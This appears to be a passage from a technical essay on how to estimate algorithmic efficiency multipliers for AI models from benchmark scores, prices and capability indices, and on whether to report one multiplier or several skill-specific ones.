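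The same problem can create a spread between benchmarks. Suppose that the early scores on a coding benchmark come mainly from labs with inefficient recipes, and the later scores from labs with efficient ones. Progress on that benchmark will look faster than on a benchmark whose scores come from the same labs throughout, even if every lab improved equally in all skills.

### Prices for science, mathematics and software engineering

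The most direct comparison between domains uses prices instead of training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. Their main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

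| Benchmark | Yearly price reduction | 90% interval | Open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | – |

Efficiency seems to have improved about twice as fast in mathematics as in science, but the intervals overlap widely. A standard test of whether the three rates are equal gives p = 0.47, with a common rate of improvement of a factor of 7.5 a year. The test treats the three estimates as independent, although many of the same models appear in all of them. If the errors in the estimates tend to go in the same direction, the differences between the rates are more precise than the test assumes, so the test may miss a modest difference.

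Among open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, prices fall at almost the same rate for science and mathematics. Competition between providers keeps these prices close to the cost of running the models. The faster fall for mathematics among all models may therefore partly reflect changes in profit margins, although the estimates for open models are just as imprecise as those for all models.

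The rate at which prices fell varies much more within GPQA Diamond than between the three benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for models in the lowest range of scores and by a factor of 31 in the highest. These rates are a factor of 18 apart, while those for the fastest and slowest benchmarks are a factor of 2.5 apart. Comparing an easy science test with a hard mathematics test could therefore show a large gap that is due to difficulty rather than subject.

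Gundlach and colleagues also ran the regression in the other direction, predicting the log-odds of a score from the date and the price. This gives the two quantities in the multiplier formula, with price in place of compute:

| Benchmark | Gain per year at a fixed price | Gain from a tenfold higher price | Implied yearly price reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.68 | 0.57 | 16 times |
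| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.2 | 1.5 | 29 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.89 | 0.73 | 17 times |

(The last column assumes base-10 logarithms of price, which is the reading that reproduces the published reductions.)

At a fixed price, mathematics scores rose over three times as fast as science scores. But extra spending also raises mathematics scores 2.6 times as much, so the implied price reductions differ by less than a factor of 2. Scores can therefore improve at different rates even when the multipliers are nearly equal, as the single-multiplier condition requires.

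The reductions in this table are about three times as large as those in the previous one, although both tables come from the same data. Random scatter lowers the estimate when the regression predicts prices from scores and raises it when the regression predicts scores from prices. The choice between these regressions affects the estimate here more than the choice of benchmark does.

Prices are an imperfect guide to training compute. Small models trained on a lot of text, such as Llama 3 8B, are cheap to run but not to train. Reasoning models can be the opposite, because they produce many more tokens per question. Cheaper hardware also lowers prices, but it should do so about equally on every benchmark, so it matters little when comparing them. The price data are compatible with efficiency improving at one shared rate across benchmarks, and also with it improving several times faster in mathematics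 than in science.

### Persistent differences between developers

Random errors should change from one model to the next, so a pattern that lasts for several generations needs another explanation. On Epoch AI's general capability index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Epoch AI also reports that Astra is 4 points above its general score in mathematics and 2 below in software engineering, while Fable 5.1 is 3 points above in software engineering.

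Claude models showed this pattern before Fable 5.1, so it is less likely to be noise than a gap of a few points in a single model. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares successive Claude models and finds the software engineering advantage in most generations. It includes only models with at least two benchmarks in each domain, so a quirk of a single test is a less likely cause. This is fairly good evidence that models differ in more than one skill.

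However, a lasting strength in one domain does not imply a different efficiency multiplier there. Suppose every Claude model scores 3 points higher in software engineering than would be predicted from its general score. This advantage cancels in a comparison between generations, so each new model gains as much in software engineering as it does overall. The multiplier would differ between domains only if the advantage changed from one generation to the next.

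The mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within 1 point of their general scores, a smaller gap than in earlier models. Progress may therefore be somewhat faster in mathematics, but nobody can convert this into an efficiency multiplier without figures for training compute.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores for 34 models from ten labs. The two scores correlate at 0.72 across all models and above 0.87 within each lab that has at least four models. The higher correlation within labs is weak evidence of a shared skill, because a lab's newer models usually do better on both tests.

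The differences between labs are more informative. If one skill determined both scores, all labs' models would lie on the same curve, apart from error. Google's models score 5.5 points higher on GPQA than the overall trend predicts from their SWE-bench scores, and Anthropic's score 6.9 points lower. The slopes also differ, with GPQA scores rising by 1.15 points per SWE-bench point at Google and by 0.23 at DeepSeek.

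These slopes are fragile. Google's comes from five models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash cuts it from 1.15 to 0.57. The labs themselves reported most of the scores, and a model's reasoning setting can change its score a lot. GPT-5.4's distance from the trend differs by 7.8 points between two settings, almost as much as the typical distance of 8.2 points for the whole sample. Among Anthropic's recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deviates most from the trend, and its GPQA score is 9 points below that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. A lower reasoning setting could explain this drop better than a loss of scientific ability.

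### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, and a benchmark's age was one of the most consistent predictors of it. In Amin's data, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified are within 1.3 points of one another. That spread is smaller than the standard error that chance alone gives each score, which is about 1.8 points with 500 problems and scores near 80%.

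Models with equal scores on a saturated test can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model compared transcripts of different models' correct solutions to easy problems. These comparisons predicted the models' performance on harder problems with about a fifth of the squared error of a method that used only their scores on the easy problems.

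Saturation can produce false factors that reflect only difficulty, in questionnaires as well as in benchmarks. *Validation of the Parental Playfulness Questionnaire in a Russian sample* reports a factor analysis of answers from 444 parents in which items with ceiling effects formed their own factor, and attributes this to the form of the questions, not to a separate trait. To check for this problem in language models, researchers can include an easy and a hard test in both mathematics and coding. If the two hard tests group together instead of the two mathematics tests, the factor probably reflects difficulty.

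Converting scores to log-odds corrects the shape of the curve but magnifies errors in scores near 100%. With the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79, an error of one percentage point changes a multiplier by a factor of 1.1 when the score is 50%, but by a factor of 3.4 between 97% and 98%. Saturated benchmarks therefore add spread even when the analysis uses the right curve.

Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training text, raises some models' scores on one benchmark but not on other tests of the same skill. In a factor analysis, this increases that benchmark's uniqueness and weakens its correlations with other benchmarks.

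Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which major labs had published scores with ten on which they had not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. To test whether this was chance, they repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and measured the gap between the halves. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the difference was not statistically significant. But at their average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute, so an effect too small to detect in the scores can still double a multiplier.

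Training on thousands of similar problems is harder to classify than training on leaked questions, because it can raise scores on every competition-style benchmark and so look like mathematical skill. Determining whether the model has gained that skill requires a broader set of tests that includes other kinds of mathematics.

### A test of the remaining dispersion

To find out whether the dispersion is larger than error would produce, an analyst can simulate a world in which every recipe has a single multiplier. The test has five steps:

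1. Fit one shared multiplier per recipe. Each benchmark keeps its own difficulty, slope and guessing rate, but a recipe can only change the effective compute of its models.
2. Estimate the noise in the scores from repeated runs and from different labs' results for the same model.
3. Use the fitted values to generate artificial scores for the same models and benchmarks. Add the noise, and delete every cell that is empty in the real table.
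4. Estimate a multiplier for each recipe on each benchmark from the artificial scores, exactly as for the real ones. After a thousand repetitions, compare the real dispersion with the simulated values.
5. Fit a second version with a separate multiplier for each skill, and check whether it predicts new models better than the version with one.

The noise in step 2 must come from repeated measurements, not from the errors of the one-multiplier fit, because those errors already include any real differences between skills. Using them would make the simulated dispersion match the real one almost automatically, and the test would not detect those differences.

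Keeping the empty cells in step 3 matters because, as Whitfill points out, different labs may report scores on different benchmarks. The simulated tables must have the same imbalance to show how much dispersion it causes.

If the real multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude across benchmarks and the simulated ones have 0.4, the excess is √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 2. This excess could still come from quirks of individual benchmarks. To attribute it to skills, the analyst has to show that the remainders agree across benchmarks that measure the same skill, or that the skill multipliers pass step 5.

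In step 5, the analyst withholds all models from a newer recipe and reveals only some of their scores, for example on one mathematics and one coding benchmark. Both versions then predict the remaining scores. The version with separate multipliers should predict the other mathematics and coding scores more accurately if the skills are real, but it will do worse if the multipliers have mostly captured noise.

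A rough version of the simulation can be done by hand. Suppose each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points because of differences in prompts and software. Near 50%, this is an error of 0.2 in log-odds for each model, or 0.28 for the difference between two models. Dividing by the slope of 0.79 gives the multiplier a standard error of 0.36 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.3. On six benchmarks with no difference in skill, the largest multiplier would typically be about 8 times the smallest.

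By the same calculation, the ratio between two benchmarks' multipliers has a standard error of a factor of 3.2. The fourfold gap that Epoch AI found between Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore consistent with noise. The multipliers for cleaned scientific text, about 5 and over 67, differ by 2.2 standard errors, but Davidson and colleagues' figures are the extremes of a larger set, so a wide gap between them is less surprising. Noise of this size cannot explain the more than 3,900-fold gap for instruction tuning, which is about 7 standard errors.

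Ho and colleagues have carried out parts of the full test. They fitted a single capability to all benchmarks and used artificial data to test a different claim, that progress had suddenly accelerated. Their method detected an acceleration in 38% of the artificial data sets that contained none, which shows why a simulation without the effect is necessary. But they did not simulate the spread of multipliers between benchmarks.

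The evidence on prediction is also partial. Zhu found that, with a linear method, several factors predict withheld benchmark scores slightly better than a single index does. The scaling laws with several skills had mixed results when predicting the scores of larger models from known families. Their estimates of each family's efficiency are correlated across skills but unequal, which suggests that some of the spread is real. Amin withheld whole labs and predicted GPQA scores from SWE-bench scores with an average error of 9.2 points, but did not compare this with a model that has separate skills. None of these studies checked whether skill-specific multipliers predict results for the next generation of training recipes.

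The main obstacle is the shortage of models with known training compute. If the noise is the same as in the example and each of six benchmarks depends on a separate skill, about five pairs of old and new recipes would usually be enough to detect skill differences as large as the noise. Detecting differences with a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6, would take about 34 pairs. Ho and colleagues' slopes come from only three model families.

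## How many multipliers to use

An analyst of algorithmic progress can report one overall efficiency multiplier, one for each of a few estimated skills, or one for each ability on a predefined list. Each choice needs a matching way to measure models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses one scale, an extension of it from September 2026 uses four, and a set of rubrics for rating tasks uses 18. None of these takes training compute as an input, so to convert a gain on a scale into a multiplier, the analyst also has to know how much a model family's score rises with more compute.

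### One scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version of the one-ability formula from Ho and colleagues. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, ranging from chess puzzles to professional work. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across reasoning settings, then rescales it so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable score as 1. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems outside its hardest tier, so a raw score of 40% on those problems becomes 40/57, or 70%.

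The next step is to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The original paper estimated a single best value for each quantity. The current version is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values, and it allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

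The original paper's results give a rough conversion from ECI points to compute. In that paper, the two anchor models are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on average within the three Llama families. If the newer fit has similar proportions, ten times the compute adds about 10 ECI points, so a recipe that adds 10 points at constant compute has a multiplier of about 10. The multiplier would be about 7 with the slope of Llama 2 alone and about 25 with that of Llama 3.1.

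*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of an ECI point, as they do with IQ. This matters less for multipliers, because a multiplier compares the compute of two models with the same capability, and stretching the scale would not change which models are equal. The assumptions do matter when extrapolating beyond existing models.

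The index predicts most benchmarks well. Its rank correlation with individual benchmarks has a median of 0.90 and a range of 0.46 to 0.96, as Epoch AI reports, although these figures are flattering because each benchmark contributes to the index. Ho and colleagues also tried a measure that was not in their data, METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete. Capability predicted the logarithm of this time horizon with an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone managed 0.75, and the median over 18 single benchmarks was 0.62. (FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.)

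Still, Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model, and suggest versions with several dimensions as future work. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

The weight of each skill in the ECI depends partly on how test developers divide their questions into benchmarks. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions count about twice as much. A multiplier based on the ECI therefore averages over skills, using weights that nobody chose for measuring efficiency gains.

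Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but these are not a sound basis for separate multipliers. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they cannot show whether one domain improves faster than another in the long run. The mathematics index keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. If mathematical ability grew twice as fast as everything else, the general fit would assign steeper slopes to mathematics benchmarks to account for their fast-rising scores. With those slopes, the mathematics index would rise no faster than the general one.

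This rescaling would cancel out of an efficiency multiplier, because it multiplies the gains from a new recipe and from extra compute by the same factor. But an analyst would first have to measure how each domain's index rises with compute within model families.

### Four estimated skills

The four-axis version of the index came from an attempt to place people on the same scale as models. Skilled people score 98% on ARC-AGI but only 22% on GPQA Diamond when the questions are outside their own field, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ability can produce both orderings, so this version gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four positive loadings.

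| Axis | Benchmarks that define it most clearly |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual physics puzzles) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology and chemistry questions from WMDP and GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (school science), BoolQ |

Unlike Sloth's three skills and the four of Cai and colleagues, these axes include an agentic one.

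The data are very sparse for estimating four abilities. Only 6% of the score matrix is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers then ordered the human groups, assuming that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee at least as good as its members. The runs still produced different axes. They converged on one set only after the researchers also assumed that each new release in a series such as Claude Opus probably improves on the one before. With three axes instead of four, the runs produced different axes even under both assumptions.

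Four of the ten final runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis, where the positions of 18 older or smaller models also differed. The two solutions fit the scores equally well. The results for leading models hardly changed, but an efficiency multiplier compares new recipes with old ones, so uncertainty about the older models also affects the multiplier.

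To compare the versions, the researchers hid one score at a time and summed the log probability densities that each version assigned to the hidden scores. The four-axis version did better than the one-axis version by about 1,000 units (standard error 33) and better than the three-axis version by 191.

This is strong evidence that the whole table has more than one dimension, but the table includes people as well as models, and part of the improvement comes from no longer forcing both into the same order. The human groups have only about 50 scores, so they are unlikely to account for all of the improvement. However, a human score that fits badly also raises the estimated noise for every model on that benchmark.

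The test may also favour extra axes because hiding one score can leave a near-copy in the data. Different reasoning settings of the same model are separate entries, and GPQA appears both whole and in subject subsets. A fit to models alone, with whole model families held out, would be more informative about efficiency.

The assumption about new releases favours improvement on every skill before the scores come in, so when a new model has few scores, some of its apparent gain comes from the assumption. This problem is worst for older question answering, because the eight benchmarks that define this axis most purely have no results from models released after mid-2024. The data therefore cannot support a current multiplier for it.

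### Predefined abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, start from the tasks instead of the differences between models. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates the level of one kind of demand in a question. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

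Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can meet a demand of level 2, one in 100 a demand of level 3, and so on. This is meant to make a level 3 in logic comparable with a level 3 in natural science. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In a sample of 900, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the researchers.

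Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its share of correct answers against the questions' level on that scale and fitting an S-curve. At each level, they use only questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. A model with an ability of 4 should get about half of these questions right at level 4. Unlike a factor score, this figure does not change when someone adds other models to the data.

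A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one of the 15 models tested, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question has demands of only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales. It scores 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems with typical demands of around 4 and sometimes 5.

The ratings also predict success on individual questions. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the demand levels and measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

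These results do not show that measuring progress requires 18 multipliers. Each classifier learns which questions are hard for one model, whereas an efficiency multiplier describes a difference between models. If every new recipe raised all 18 abilities in the same proportions as extra compute does, the demand levels would still predict individual answers just as well, but one multiplier would be enough.

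The ability profiles are more relevant. They show that knowledge depends mostly on model size, while training in step-by-step reasoning makes models better at quantitative and logical reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding other people's minds. Some of these gains appear even in a model with 7 billion parameters. This pattern is consistent with reasoning training having a larger multiplier for some abilities than for others, although Zhou and colleagues did not estimate multipliers.

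The approach assumes that the list contains the abilities that matter and that a language model can rate them reliably. The first version covers only text, has few good questions at level 5 or above, and leaves the calibration against human success rates to future work. The three approaches compare as follows:

| | One index | Four estimated skills | 18 predefined abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | One ability explains every score | Strength in one skill can offset weakness in another; new releases usually improve | The rubrics cover the abilities that matter |
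| Predicts | Scores on most benchmarks | Hidden scores, much better than one axis | Success on single questions, even from new benchmarks |
| Loses | Differences between skills | Certainty about the axes | Simplicity, since every multiplier needs its own compute slope |

### What a headline multiplier hides

Suppose a year of better recipes gives an efficiency multiplier of 3 on one skill and 30 on another. A benchmark's multiplier is a weighted geometric mean of the skill multipliers, so weighting the two skills equally gives √(3 × 30), or 9.5. Putting 80% of the weight on the slower-improving skill gives 4.8, and putting 80% on the faster one gives 19, so the choice of tests alone can change the result fourfold.

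The difference matters more over several years. Suppose a model becomes useful for some job when its effective compute for the relevant skill reaches 1,000 times today's level, and the yearly gains continue. The waiting time is then:

| Multiplier used | Constant training compute | Training compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (slower skill) | 6.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 9.5 (headline) | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
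| 30 (faster skill) | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

With constant compute, dates estimated from the headline figure are more than three years too early for the slower-improving skill and about a year too late for the faster one. Rapid growth in compute shrinks these errors to about half a year or less, because it raises effective compute for both skills at once.

### The case for one and the case for several

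One multiplier makes the best use of scarce data. Even on a single capability scale, estimates of yearly progress vary fivefold depending on which Llama family is used, and dividing the same scores among four skills would make each estimate less reliable. A single index can also link old benchmarks to new ones, so it can track progress after any one test stops being useful, whereas the tests of a particular skill may all saturate within a few years.

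For many purposes, the average is also what people need. A forecast of AI progress as a whole concerns models that will do many kinds of work, and shared growth in compute makes differences between skills less important. A single agreed figure is harder to misuse, because an advocate of fast or slow timelines with a dozen multipliers to choose from can quote whichever suits the argument.

However, more data would make a single multiplier more precise without making it correct for any particular skill. In the example, even a perfect estimate of 9.5 is wrong by a factor of 3 for both skills, and the error grows to a factor of 10 after two years of such progress. A single multiplier also depends on which tests exist. The ECI includes so few cybersecurity benchmarks that Epoch AI had to add 34 to build an index for that field.

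There is also good reason to expect uneven progress. Developers can train models on mathematics and programming by automatically checking the answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A multiplier from mathematics and programming tests could therefore be far too high for legal advice, for example. Someone planning for a specific risk or occupation needs separate estimates, even if they are rough.

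### Criteria for choosing

How many multipliers to use depends first on the decision they will inform. One multiplier suits a forecast of overall progress if the benchmarks resemble the work being forecast. Ho and colleagues suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks they find most relevant. A decision about cyberattacks or automated mathematics calls for a multiplier from that domain, reported with its larger error.

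Separate multipliers also have to differ by more than their errors. Let the true log multipliers have a standard deviation of τ between skills, and let each estimate have an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. For K skills, using each skill's own estimate gives an average squared error of σ². Using the mean of all the estimates for every skill gives

τ²(1 − 1/K) + σ²/K.

The separate estimates are more accurate exactly when τ is larger than σ, whatever the number of skills. Suppose there are four skills, τ is 0.3 orders of magnitude and σ is 0.4. The typical error is then a factor of 2.5 with separate multipliers and 2.1 with a single one, even though the skills differ.

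A compromise between the mean and each skill's own estimate is more accurate than either. The analyst starts from the mean and moves a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the way towards each skill's estimate. Here that fraction is 0.36, and the typical error falls to a factor of 1.9. If the multipliers of 3 and 30 were estimates of this quality, the analyst would report about 6 and 14. The method needs a value for τ from a test that separates real dispersion from noise.

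Training compute must also be known for enough models. Estimating a separate compute slope for each skill requires several families that include models of different sizes, all with scores on at least two tests of that skill. A commenter under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that small models have more gaps in their scores.

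Finally, the skills have to mean the same thing at the start and end of the period. According to Zhou and colleagues, reasoning abilities may have barely distinguished models before 2025 and became more informative once developers trained models to reason step by step. A factor analysis of the earlier models could have missed these abilities. The ADeLe Team, which includes the same researchers, makes a related objection to the ECI, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the data.

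An analyst can check whether estimated skills are stable over time by fitting older and newer models separately and comparing the loadings on benchmarks the two groups share. If those benchmarks group differently in the two fits, a multiplier for "reasoning" over the whole period has no clear meaning. Predefined scales avoid this problem as long as later versions keep the old levels unchanged, which Zhou and colleagues plan to do when they extend the scales beyond level 5.
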